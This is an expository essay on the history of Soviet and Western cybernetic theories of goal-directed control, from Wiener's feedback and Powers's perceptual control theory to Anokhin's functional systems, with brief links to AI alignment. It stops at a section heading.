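# Soviet and Western cybernetics on goal-directed control, and its lessons for AI alignment

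## What were the two schools, and what did each try to explain?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. The field takes its name from *Cybernetics* (1948), a book by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of the field concerns how a system can pursue a goal and correct itself on the way, as when a cat stalks a bird, a gun tracks an aircraft or a ministry runs an economy. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, two largely separate groups of researchers built theories of this, one in the United States and Britain and the other in the Soviet Union. Soviet physiologists had started on the problem before the word "cybernetics" was in use.

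### The puzzle of purpose

Someone reaches for a glass in order to drink. The drinking explains the reaching, but it has not happened yet, and it will not happen if the glass falls over first. Causes come before their effects, so how can a future state that may never exist steer what a body or a machine does now? Philosophers call explanation by ends "teleology", and many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to let the future cause the past.

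A household thermostat shows one way a machine can pursue a goal. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. Engineers call the 20 the reference value, or set point, which is the value a control system is meant to bring its measured signal to. A thermometer supplies the measured signal. The comparator measures the difference between the sensed value and the wanted or expected one, here 3 degrees. Because the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the furnace on. As the room warms, the thermometer reading rises and the difference shrinks, and at zero the furnace goes off. The thermometer reading is the feedback, which is information about an action's effect that returns to the system that acted and serves to correct it.

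This loop responds only to the current dial setting of 20 and the current reading of 17. The room's temperature an hour from now has no effect on it.

The thermostat also shows how much a theory of goals still has to explain. Wiener pointed out that a badly designed one can send the temperature of a house into violent oscillation, so success depends on the timing and strength of the correction as well as on having a reference value and feedback. A thermostat directly controls only its thermometer's reading, and the room follows only as long as that reading is accurate. If someone holds a lamp under the thermometer, the furnace stops while the room stays cold. A theory of thermostats can leave out the householder who sets the target to 20 degrees, but nobody sets a target for a hungry dog, so a theory of animals has to explain where their goals come from.

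These gaps matter for artificial intelligence. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. To align a system, people must specify the intended goal, get it into the system, and then find out which goal, if any, the system actually has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "defining the system's purpose" in its section on developing trustworthy systems. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a natural way to measure goal-directedness is to compare an agent's actions with the best possible actions for a candidate goal. Proposing a candidate goal requires some idea of what a goal is and where in a system to look for one. The cyberneticians had been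 arguing about both questions, for animals and machines, decades earlier.

### Guns, hospitals and a light show

Wiener came to the subject by working on anti-aircraft guns with Julian Bigelow. At the start of the Second World War, aircraft flew at a sizeable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so the gun had to point to where the plane would be when the shell arrived. That meant computing the plane's future position from its past track. A human pilot steered the target, and in most of the equipment a human gunner was part of the aiming system, so the mathematics had to cover people as well as machinery. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary action. They took the idea to Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School whose monthly dinners on scientific method Wiener attended, and the three published a paper on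 purpose in 1943.

In gunnery, a goal is a target that somebody else supplies in coordinates, and success means a small error. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who worked in English mental hospitals, started from a different kind of goal. Andrew Pickering, a historian of cybernetics, quotes Ashby's view from 1948 that the brain is "not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine" in his chapter on Britain in Hui's collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024). Ashby's model brain, the homeostat, was an electrical device that changed its own circuits at random until its internal currents settled down. Nobody specified the settings in advance. A goal in this sense is close to staying alive, in that a few vital quantities have to remain within limits and anything that keeps them there will do.

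Gordon Pask, also British and a generation younger, built machines for performers. His Musicolour of the early 1950s turned a musician's playing into a light show, and it stopped responding when the playing became repetitive, so the musician had to try something new. The musician and the machine both shaped the performance, and Pask called this kind of exchange "conversation".

The American William Powers, who had trained in physics, later argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that animals vary their actions to hold their perceptions at reference values. For Powers, every goal is a goal about a signal, so the lamp under the thermometer would be an example of how goals work in general.

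Wiener and Ashby defined cybernetics differently. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, Wiener meant the whole field of control and communication theory, in machines or in animals, while Ashby meant the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". Pickering emphasizes the difference between the American and the British work. In his account, Wiener's control holds a quantity fixed despite disturbances, whereas the British dealt with systems too complex for anyone to dictate to, and could only try to get along with them. This contrast is slightly overstated, because Ashby's homeostat also responds to disturbance until it reaches a balance, much as a thermostat does, although it has no dial for setting a target.

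### Reflexes, plans and seaports

Soviet work on goals began in physiology, under the influence of Ivan Pavlov, who explained behaviour through reflexes, in which the nervous system connects a stimulus to a response. His orthodox followers compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard. Pyotr Anokhin, who had started his career under Pavlov in the 1920s, came to think that the reflex left out any report on whether the response had worked. He published on feedback in 1935, thirteen years before Wiener's book. This work grew into his theory of the functional system, meaning the processes in an organism that combine to bring about one useful result. Anokhin (1973) restated the theory in general form near the end of his life, in *Principal Issues of the General Theory of Functional Systems*. *A functional systems view on neural tracking of natural speech* says that the theory breaks with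 the reflex by holding that a future goal, rather than a set of past stimuli, determines behaviour. Anokhin's standard case is the hungry animal, so his goals are things that an organism needs and has to work out for itself.

Nikolai Bernstein studied movement, starting with how workers used hammers and chisels. He saw a goal as a task the body has to accomplish in surroundings that never repeat exactly. He compared the organism to a player in a game with its environment, "a game where the rules are not defined" (quoted by Slava Gerovitch in Hui's collection).

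Bernstein's allies and the orthodox Pavlovians argued through the 1950s and 1960s. Gerovitch (2003), in *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology*, describes the dispute as a clash between two machine comparisons. The Pavlovians compared nervous activity to a switchboard, while the "cybernetic physiologists" compared the body to a servomechanism (a powered device that corrects its own position) and the brain to a computer. Each side accused the other of treating living things as mechanisms, but neither saw its own comparison as mechanistic.

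In Kiev, the system to be controlled was a national economy rather than an animal. Viktor Glushkov directed the Ukrainian Institute of Cybernetics and campaigned for OGAS, a nationwide computer system for managing the economy. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, traces the idea of automated control of the socialist economy to Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral, in the late 1950s, and adds that nobody built OGAS in the form Glushkov intended. A goal here is primarily a plan supplied by planners, and the difficulty is conveying it to the factories and learning in time what they have done.

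Soviet cybernetics could cover both a hungry dog and a national economy partly because of how Soviet scientists first presented it. Three mathematicians, Anatoly Kitov, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, made the public case for cybernetics in a 1955 journal article, after years in which the Soviet press had denounced the subject. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, notes that they took the computer as their basic comparison, where Wiener had used the servomechanism. A computer can, at least in principle, regulate anything that someone can describe to it, while a servomechanism does only one job.

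Mikhail Tsetlin and Izrail Gelfand, two Moscow researchers, doubted that anyone could describe enough. Tsetlin was a mathematician at an institute that did defence work. In 1958 he and Gelfand opened an informal seminar on mathematical models in physiology, where they asked how nerve centres could act together without a huge number of connections. Their answer included an odd definition of purposeful behaviour, which is that a system behaves purposefully when it minimises its interaction with its environment. Gerovitch, in Hui's collection, interprets this as an expression of Soviet intellectuals' wish for a state that would leave them alone.

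Dmitry Pospelov, the other Moscow figure, worked on the control of large systems such as seaports and cities. (He should not be confused with Germogen Pospelov, the retired air force general who won AI its place in the Academy of Sciences.) Dmitry Pospelov's method, situational control, uses descriptions of situations in a language close to the users' own. It suits systems whose purpose nobody can write as a quantity to maximise, and whose parts include people with wills of their own. Kirtchik observes that the circle around Tsetlin thought local coordination worked better than central command in such systems, and that this view, applied to organisations, went against official ideology. It is also hard to reconcile with any plan to run a country from one network. Glushkov and Tsetlin, though both Soviet cyberneticians, had very different ideas of how a large system should reach a goal.

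There was more agreement on the status of the machine. According to Kirtchik, the prevailing view in Soviet AI was that a computer is a tool to think with and has no intellect of its own. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov accepted in 1961 that science could in principle model the human mind, though he called himself "a big sceptic" in practice. Most of his colleagues hardly considered what goals the machine itself might have, and saw the goal as belonging to the people who used it.

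Each theorist's work and background explain fairly well which case they had in mind when they said "goal", whether an enemy aircraft or an empty stomach, but they explain the theories less well. Anokhin and Bernstein worked in the same country on neighbouring problems and still reached different theories. Gerovitch goes further and ties whole national styles to daily life: American AI researchers pictured thought as choosing among given options, as in a supermarket, while Soviet researchers pictured it as creating an option where none was on offer. Kirtchik warns, rightly it seems, that such explanations can mislead, since Soviet writers praised creativity mainly to attack mechanical pictures of the mind and did not object to freedom of choice.

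### Timeline, 1935 to 1989

Politics shaped the course of Soviet cybernetics. Peters, following Gerovitch, identifies a period of official rejection from 1948 to 1953, one of enthusiasm from 1955 to 1964, and then a long period under Leonid Brezhnev in which cybernetics served the existing state. Levien and Maron wrote their 1964 survey, *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union*, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. They wrote it partly for American government and military readers who knew of the intense Soviet interest.

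| Year | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | | Anokhin publishes his early account of feedback |
| 1943 | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow publish their paper on purpose | |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* | The period of official rejection begins |
| 1952 | Ashby publishes *Design for a Brain* | |
| 1955 | | Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev defend cybernetics in print |
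| 1958 | | Gelfand and Tsetlin open their seminar |
| 1959 | | The Academy of Sciences founds a council on cybernetics under Berg |
| 1960 | | Wiener attends a conference in Moscow |
| 1964 | Levien and Maron survey the Soviet field | Dmitry Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin start a seminar on human thinking and machines |
| 1967 | Bernstein's papers appear in English | |
| 1968 | Pask exhibits a group of interacting robots in London | |
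| 1973 | Powers publishes *Behavior: The Control of Perception* | Anokhin restates his theory; the Academy sets up a council on AI |
| 1975 | | Tbilisi hosts the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence |
| 1986 | | Dmitry Pospelov publishes his book on situational control |
| 1989 | | Researchers found the Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence |

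## How did Western cybernetics turn purpose into feedback?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that science needs the notion of purpose and that some machines have purposes in their own right. They reached this conclusion through a "behavioristic" approach, which records what the surroundings do to an object (its input) and what the object does to its surroundings (its output), and ignores the inside. A "functional" study looks at the inside. A cat and a homing torpedo both chase things, although they differ greatly inside, since the cat is mostly protein and the torpedo mostly metal.

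### Sorting behaviour

The classification works by repeated division. At each step the three men kept the half that interested them and split it again.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its output. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which only steers energy that the air provides.

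"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. The paper admits that this definition is vague, and its examples make the distinction clearer. A roulette wheel has no purpose because its makers designed it to have none. A clock has no purpose of its own, even though its maker had one, because its hands are not heading for any particular position. A gun has none either, since anyone can fire it at nothing, but a torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose.

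Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but has no feedback, because it is too fast for signals from the snake's eyes to reach its muscles in time to change the movement. A machine that steers towards a moving light corrects its course all the way. Its feedback is negative, meaning that signals from the goal restrict any output that would overshoot it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, notes an inconsistency in the 1943 paper, which also states that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. That would exclude the snake's strike. To resolve this, he proposes that the snake needs a signal from the frog to start the strike, but none to guide it.

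Behaviour with feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to and a bloodhound follows a trail, both without predicting, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Predictions also differ in order. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's. Shooting with a bow takes prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders they can manage.

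"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" keeps the old word "teleology" for purpose controlled by feedback. A torpedo, like a thermostat, responds only to a present error, so teleology in this sense does not conflict with determinism. The paper also declares purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final", which is a strange claim about a device that works by cause and effect. Nahas considers several readings and prefers the one in which causes belong to the study of an object's inside and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour. That reading fits the paper's last sentence, but it does not make the claim much less strange.

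The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whom Wiener had known at Harvard, had discussed a very similar thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. The engineers added experience of how feedback goes wrong. If the light-seeking machine turns too far, it gets a stronger signal in the opposite direction, turns too far that way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient can sit still without trouble, but when asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, makes larger and larger swings until the water spills. From this the researchers guessed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. One shared symptom is weak evidence for a claim about a whole organ, but the guess gave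 physiologists something to test, which most philosophical writing about purpose had not.

### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected to nearly every step. *Philosophy of Science* printed his attack, a reply and his rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that their paper seemed to contain little "to which he does not emphatically object".

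Some objections were that the 1943 definitions were too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that if behaviour is any change in an object's relation to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also argued that a torpedo tied by the nose to a ship that hauls it in would count as purposeful under the 1943 criteria. The torpedo ends up against the hull, and the rope pulls it back into line if a wave knocks it sideways.

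His other objection was that behaviour can be directed at a goal that does not exist. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, and their search was clearly purposeful. But there is no Grail, so it could not send them signals, and they could not come to stand in any relation to it. Nahas lists a related case, the growth of an organism towards an adult form that does not exist yet.

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener maintained their position on machines. One of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a later book on purposeful behaviour, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They saw no important difference, for the analysis of the car's behaviour, between a human driver and suitable sensors and controls. They also widened the classification to include passive things with a purpose, such as a compass needle.

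*A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (Rózsahegyi, 1969), a Hungarian study of the "inner goal" in cybernetics, lists the goals that the reply assigned to machines. A sound-homing torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, a light-seeking machine's is the light, and a rabbit-chasing mechanical dog's is the rabbit. These answers make the trouble with the Grail worse, because if the goal is the thing that gives off the signals, something that does not exist cannot be a goal. They also conflict with the 1943 definition of a goal as a final condition. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose argument Rózsahegyi discusses, pointed out in 1963 that a final condition comes after the behaviour and so cannot guide it, while the object that guides it exists throughout and is not a final condition.

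Rózsahegyi's solution is that neither the object nor its signals determine the goal. The same lamp can attract one machine and repel another, depending on the wiring, so the goal must be the relation between machine and lamp that the wiring tends to produce. But somebody chose the wiring, so the explanation depends on the people who built the machine, whom Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to leave out.

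The objection about the still object is minor. It shows that "behaviour" was too broad a word, but the first division excludes the object anyway, because it supplies no energy. The same division would have excluded the torpedo on the rope, since the ship does the pulling, but Rosenblueth and Wiener made a mistake when they gave up that defence to let in the compass needle.

The objection about missing goals succeeds against the paper as written, but not against feedback itself. Suppose a knight carries a description of the Grail in his head and compares every cup he finds with it. No cup matches, so the difference never falls to zero and he keeps searching. This all happens in the present and does not require the Grail to exist. But this repair places the goal among the knight's internal states, which a "behavioristic" study does not cover. In his rejoinder, Taylor also turned to internal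 states, making purpose depend on an agent's desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly enough to cover a man who sits down without thinking about the chair. Engineers could use a simpler internal goal, the reference value.

### One loop in numbers

The 1943 paper contains no equations, but the simplest feedback loop needs only one. Take a furnace that heats in proportion to the error, instead of switching on and off. Let *r* be the setting on the dial and *y* the temperature of the room. Let *d* be the temperature at which the room would settle with no heating at all. The gain *K* is the number of degrees of heating that the furnace supplies for each degree of error. Then

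y = K(r − y) + d

The temperature stands on both sides because it affects the furnace and the furnace affects it. Collecting the terms in *y* gives

y = (Kr + d)/(1 + K)

If the dial is set to 20 degrees on a day when the unheated room would be at 5, the room settles at (180 + 5)/10 = 18.5 degrees with a gain of 9, and at (1980 + 5)/100 = 19.85 degrees with a gain of 99. It never reaches 20 because the furnace's heat is proportional to the error, so with no error there would be no heat. With a gain of 9, the error of 1.5 degrees produces 13.5 degrees of heating, which raises the room from 5 to 18.5.

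The loop resists disturbances well despite this small shortfall. It divides every disturbance by 1 + *K*, without measuring the weather. If the weather turns and *d* drops from 5 to 0, the room cools by half a degree at the lower gain and by a twentieth of a degree at the higher one.

The equation gives the temperature at which the loop settles, but a loop with a very high gain may never settle. Suppose the heating at each step depends on the reading one step earlier, and the room starts at 5 degrees. With a gain of 9, the next temperature is 9 × 15 + 5 = 140 degrees, and the one after that is 9 × (20 − 140) + 5 = −1,075 degrees. No real furnace could do this, but the temperature overshoots in one direction and then the other, like the hand of the patient with the glass of water. A loop with a high gain has to apply its correction gradually, or the delay will keep it from settling.

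The equation also doesn't determine *r*. With the same furnace and the same algebra, the room goes to nearly 20 if *r* is 20 and nearly 35 if *r* is 35. The householder sets the thermostat, and a naval officer chooses the torpedo's target. *The Things We Do* similarly criticizes early cybernetics as a whole for leaving open how a system represents a purpose and where the purpose comes from. It adds that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* lists "purpose" only as part of "purpose tremor", the name of the patients' condition. Later cyberneticians took up different parts of the problem. Ashby's theory of regulation concerns what a controller needs to block disturbances, Pask revised what "goal" means, and William Powers made the most direct attempt to explain where *r* comes from.

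### Powers: goals that set goals

Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, used the engineers' feedback loop as a model of a person. Powers and Clark were physicists, and the model has the same parts as a thermostat. Inside the body, a reference signal replaces the dial setting and a sensed signal replaces the thermometer reading. If "some (unnamed) agency" alters the reference signal, the sensed signal follows it. They set aside the problem of delay by considering only time scales on which the loop has already settled. They wrote that they would "give up right here" if they had to design such a system to stay stable, but human beings are normally stable, so they assumed that the details work out. That assumption is defensible in a theory of people, but an engineer building such a system would have to work out the details.

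When there is more than one loop, the unnamed agency that sets a loop's reference value can be a higher loop. For example, one loop might control how stretched a muscle feels, and a higher one where the hand is. If the higher loop pushed on the arm directly, the lower loop would treat the push as a disturbance and cancel it, just as the furnace cancels the weather. With the gain of 99 used above, a direct push of 5 degrees shifts the result by 0.05, whereas raising the reference value by 5 shifts it by 4.95. Powers and colleagues concluded that the only workable way to control a loop from above is through its reference signal, so in their model the output of a higher loop is a goal for a lower one. Someone who wants a drink sets a reference for where the glass should be, that loop sets one for the position of the hand, and so on down to the muscles, without any level sending out a list of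 movements.

This became perceptual control theory. Its main claim, reflected in the word "perceptual", is that every loop controls only what it senses, like the thermostat with a lamp under its thermometer. Psychologists had asked which stimulus produces which behaviour in animals, but Powers reversed the order of explanation and asked which perception the behaviour keeps constant.

A tracking task of the kind that Powers (1978) used tests the two views against each other. A person watches a screen with a fixed mark and a moving spot, and uses a handle to try to keep the spot on the mark. The spot's position is the sum of the handle's position and a slow, irregular disturbance that the experimenter adds. The person never sees the disturbance itself. If the hand responds to what the eye sees, the handle's movements ought to match the spot's. The loop equation instead predicts that the handle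 will nearly cancel the disturbance. With the mark at zero and a gain of 99, a disturbance that would move the spot 100 millimetres to the right produces 99 millimetres of handle movement to the left, leaving the spot 1 millimetre off the mark. In practised people, the handle's movements do nearly mirror the unseen disturbance, with a correlation near −1, and correlate only weakly with those of the visible spot.

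The result is striking, but it reveals less about psychology than it seems to. Anyone who keeps the spot still, by whatever means, must move the handle opposite to the disturbance, because the two have to add up to roughly zero. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that the person did the task well. The experiment does give reason to doubt that the cause of behaviour can be found in the visible stimulus, but it does not test the hierarchy. The person kept the spot on the mark because the experimenter asked them to, so here too the reference value came from outside.

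When no experimenter sets an animal's highest reference values, they must come from somewhere else. In his 1973 book, Powers supposed that the animal inherits some of them, for quantities that its body has to keep within limits. Evolution therefore sets these values, as the householder sets the thermostat. When one of these quantities stays in error for long, the nervous system reorganises itself at random until the error shrinks, which is very close to what Ashby's homeostat did. This accounts for hunger, but it is a much less complete explanation of the wish to finish a crossword, because many steps link blood sugar to that wish and the theory doesn't specify most of them.

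In the late 1970s, Powers wrote that the cybernetic revolution in psychology, which had looked imminent around 1950, was "still just about to start". He blamed the delay on four blunders, one of which was matching parts of the control diagram to the wrong parts of the animal. Powers and colleagues had already noticed a likely source of this confusion, a diagram in which Wiener labelled the reference value "input". The label is harmless for a gun-laying machine, because the operator feeds in the reference value from outside. But a psychologist who reads "input" as "stimulus" will look for an animal's goals in its surroundings.

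### Miller, Galanter and Pribram: goals with parts

Also in 1960, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram's *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* proposed replacing the reflex with a unit called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. Their best-known example is a person hammering a nail. The person tests whether the nail's head sticks up. If it does, they operate by hammering, then test again. Once the head is flush with the wood, they exit and go on to something else.

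Hammering consists of two movements, each with its own test. The hammer goes up until it is high enough, then comes down until it has struck. The "operate" stage of the large unit thus contains two smaller units, and the large unit may sit inside the "operate" stage of building a shed. A goal breaks down into subgoals until the muscles can carry out each one directly.

The hierarchy of TOTE units resembles the one in Powers's theory, and both descend from the servomechanism. In Powers's version, all the levels run at the same time, and the upper ones continually adjust the goals of the lower ones. In TOTE, the carpenter passes from one test to the next, much as a program calls a subroutine and waits for it to finish. The TOTE unit is therefore good at describing tasks that end, but clumsy for continuous ones such as keeping a car in its lane. It also explains less about where goals come from,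 because the condition for each test is already set. Miller, Galanter and Pribram held that people mostly get their plans from memory or from others, and choose between them according to their values.

### Von Holst and Mittelstaedt: a copy of the command

The German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt had started from a different problem in 1950. When an animal turns its head, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and they wanted to know how the animal can tell this from a scene that is really moving.

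Von Holst and Mittelstaedt put a fly in a striped drum. When the drum turns right, a reflex makes the fly turn right too, which keeps it in step with the stripes. When the drum is still and the fly turns right of its own accord, the stripes sweep left across its eyes. The reflex should then turn the fly back, so that it could never turn voluntarily. Many physiologists supposed that the nervous system switches the reflex off during a voluntary movement. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested this by twisting the fly's head 180 degrees and fixing it there, which reverses the direction in which the stripes seem to move. If the reflex were switched off, the reversal should make no difference to a voluntary turn, but the fly spun round and round.

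According to their reafference principle, the nervous system keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and compares the copy with the signal that comes back from the senses. Suppose the fly turns 10 degrees to the right. Based on the copy, it expects to see a sweep of 10 degrees to the left, and when it sees exactly that, it has nothing to react to. If the drum has also moved by 3 degrees, the fly responds to the 3-degree difference. With its head on backwards, the fly expects a sweep of 10 degrees to the left but sees one of 10 degrees to the right. The 20-degree mismatch makes it turn further right, and every further turn increases the mismatch.

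The comparator in this scheme compares the returning signal with what the animal expects, whereas a thermostat compares the temperature with what the householder wants. According to the theory of Powers and colleagues, a copy of a command to the muscles shouldn't be compared with a sensation, because the same command has different effects in different conditions. For example, it will lift an empty cup higher than a full one. In their model, the signal from above specifies the sensation that the lower loop should bring about, never the force it should produce. The loop can therefore compare that signal directly with the returning one, and no copy is necessary.

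The twisted fly does not settle the dispute, because a fly built to Powers's design would also spin. Such a fly would turn by raising its reference value for the movement of the stripes. If its head were turned round, the error signal would have the wrong sign and each correction would add to the error. The criticism is partly fair, because von Holst and Mittelstaedt did not explain how a nervous system could convert a command to the legs or wings into an expected movement across the eye. But an animal that can predict what it is about to see does not have to wait for sensory signals, unlike a loop that only compares sensations with reference values.

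## How does a functional system form a goal and check the result?

Anokhin objected that Pavlov's reflex ends with an action, whether or not the action has worked. If someone reaches for a knife and picks up a fork, the act is still a complete reflex with no error in it, because the nerves carried a stimulus and the hand closed on something. Yet the person notices the mistake, which requires a signal about what the hand is holding and something to compare that signal with. The reflex arc, the path from the senses through the nervous system to the muscles and glands, contains neither.

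Anokhin's alternative unit, the functional system, ends when the organism gets a useful result. In *The Functional System Theory of an Organism and Its Application in Research*, Zilov (1975) writes that the anatomical system of heart and blood vessels is not a functional system, because it needs nerves and hormones to keep blood pressure steady. The heart also works for other functional systems, such as the one that keeps body temperature steady.

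Some results from Pavlov's own laboratory were hard to explain as reflexes. Konstantin Sudakov points out in *The Theory of Functional Systems* (1997) that Pavlov could train dogs to respond to a food signal only when they were hungry, although a fed dog has the same ears, nerves and glands. Pavlov also repeatedly gave dogs the same series of signals, then replaced every signal with a light. The dogs responded to each light as they had to the signal it replaced.

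Pavlov wrote about a "goal reflex" in 1916 and then dropped the subject. Anokhin, a former pupil whom Zilov quotes, guessed that Pavlov dropped it because goals would have forced him to rebuild much of his theory. Some Pavlovians saw no need to rebuild anything. Asratyan (1974), in *Conditional Reflex Theory and Motivational Behavior*, still explained motivated behaviour by reflexes, though by then the reflex arc had many branches, which passed through every main level of the nervous system.

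### A hungry dog in eight stages

From the early 1930s, Anokhin's laboratory tested dogs on a stand with feeding troughs on both sides. One signal meant food on the right and another meant food on the left. The dog had to choose a side, and the experimenters recorded its movements as well as its saliva. *Theory of Functional Systems, Adaptive Critics and Neural Networks* (Red'ko, Prokhorov and Burtsev, 2004) divides an act like this into eight stages.

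The act begins with afferent synthesis ("afferent" signals travel inwards to the brain). In this stage the brain combines four things: the dog's hunger, its memory of earlier meals, its surroundings and the signal that triggers the act. In 1937 Anokhin's colleague Laptev showed how much the surroundings matter by following a bell with food in the morning and with an electric shock in the evening. In the same chamber, the dog learned to respond to the same bell with feeding reflexes in the morning and defensive ones in the evening, so the time of day determined which reaction the bell triggered.

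The need matters just as much. Zilov describes rabbits that had eaten their fill and had electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that helps produce hunger. When the current came on, the rabbits looked around, then searched, then ate. Stimulating neighbouring areas had no such clear effect. So an experimenter can create the need artificially, and the rest of the act follows. However, the nineteenth-century physiologist Ivan Sechenov said that hunger "can get an animal to its feet" but gives it no direction.

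The next stage is the decision, in which the dog chooses one of the acts open to it. Normal dogs sat in the middle of the stand between signals. After another colleague, Shumilina, removed the front part of their frontal lobes, the dogs ran from one trough to the other throughout the experiment. The operation alone did not cause this, since dogs that had only ever eaten on one side stayed calm after it until a single feeding on the other side set them running too. Anokhin's school concluded that the brain brings the information for a decision together in the frontal lobes. The experiment shows only that a dog with two options needs its frontal lobes to wait. Zilov admits that nobody yet knew how the brain weighs one possible result against another.

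Once the dog has decided to go right, its brain forms the acceptor of action results. This is a stored description of the signals it should receive if the act succeeds, such as the sight, smell and taste of bread in the right-hand trough. Anokhin also gave the example of a person picking up a jug of water. Before the hand reaches the jug, the brain has prepared for its feel, its temperature and the weight that shows it is full.

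At about the same time, the brain puts together the action program, which covers much more than the leg muscles. Shidlovsky, also in Anokhin's laboratory, compared dogs that received their food right at the muzzle with dogs that had to cross a small obstacle first. The signal for food sharply raised heart activity and breathing in the dogs that faced the obstacle, even before they made any effort, but hardly changed either in the other dogs. Dogs that had learned to lift a hind leg at a signal also prepared for the movement, shifting their weight onto the other three legs a fraction of a second before the lift so that they wouldn't fall over.

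The dog then runs to the right and gets bread in its mouth. Reverse afferentation carries signals about this result back to the brain. Anokhin distinguished it from the signals that muscles and joints send during a movement. Those signals help steer the legs, but the dog cannot learn from them whether there is bread in the trough, just as a person cannot learn from the position of their fingers whether they have picked up a knife or a fork. Finally, the brain compares the signals about the result with the acceptor. If they match, the act is over, and another need can direct the dog's behavior.

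A mismatch triggers what Pavlov called the orienting reaction. The dog stops and looks around. With this new information, the brain repeats the afferent synthesis, makes a new decision and tries a new action. The cycle continues until the result matches the acceptor's prediction.

A thermostat has a comparator and feedback too, but the householder supplies its reference value. Zilov considers this the basic difference between organisms and machines, since even a simple organism works out for itself, during afferent synthesis, which result it needs at the moment. This addition to the feedback loop explains why the same dog seeks food at noon and water an hour later. It explains less about the needs themselves. A dog inherits the requirement that its blood contain a certain amount of sugar rather than deciding on it, as Powers also supposed.

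### Blood pressure

Anokhin's school applied the same scheme to processes that involve no outward behaviour. The main example in Zilov (1975, in *The Anokhin Theory of the Functional System*) is blood pressure, where the useful result is a pressure that lets the organs do their work. When the pressure rises, receptors in the blood vessel walls send signals to the medulla, at the base of the brain. These signals inhibit the centre that keeps the vessels narrow. The heart slows and the kidneys produce more urine, so the pressure falls. If it falls too far, opposing mechanisms raise it again.

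These corrections work at different speeds. According to Konstantin Sudakov, artery width and heart rhythm change almost at once, circulating blood volume changes much later, and the kidneys and blood cell production respond later still. He also distinguishes between "strict" constants, such as blood acidity, where any deviation is fatal, and "plastic" ones, such as blood pressure, which can shift for a fairly long time without disrupting normal life.

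It is hard to find all eight stages in this. Most of it is an ordinary feedback loop, with nothing one would naturally call a decision. Sudakov writes that all functional systems share the same central organisation, but then exempts the chemical ones, which have none. The claim to have found one plan for everything from blood chemistry to social life is therefore weaker than it sounds. However, anticipation does play some part in circulation, since the hearts of Shidlovsky's dogs sped up before the obstacle. An animal about to exert itself needs a different circulation from one at rest, so the right level depends on what it is going to do next.

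The body corrects its blood pressure well, yet millions of people have high blood pressure. Zilov attributes this to prolonged negative emotion and describes an experiment on rabbits that supports his explanation. The researchers implanted electrodes in another part of the hypothalamus, the ventromedial area, where stimulation always produced fear. They then placed the rabbits in stands and stimulated this area without a break for many hours, while recording blood pressure in the femoral artery, breathing, and the electrical activity of the heart and muscles.

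Blood pressure first rose by 30 to 40 millimetres of mercury, then gradually fell during the first hour, although the current was still on. Zilov takes this fall as a sign that the mechanisms lowering the pressure were stronger than those raising it. Later the pressure rose considerably and stayed high. The rabbits' heartbeats became irregular, some animals had acute heart failure, and electron microscopy showed changes typical of a heart attack.

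The fall and later rise fit a regulator that compensates for a while and then is overwhelmed. But any feedback loop with limited strength would behave like this, so the experiment does not show that an acceptor exists or that the result is compared with a stored one. It also leaves open whether the regulator was overwhelmed or had started to maintain a higher pressure. Switching off the current would help to distinguish the two, because an overwhelmed regulator should bring the pressure straight back down. Hours in a stand may also frighten a rabbit, so the stimulated rabbits have to be compared with rabbits that spend as long in the stand without the current.

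### Crossed nerves and swapped food

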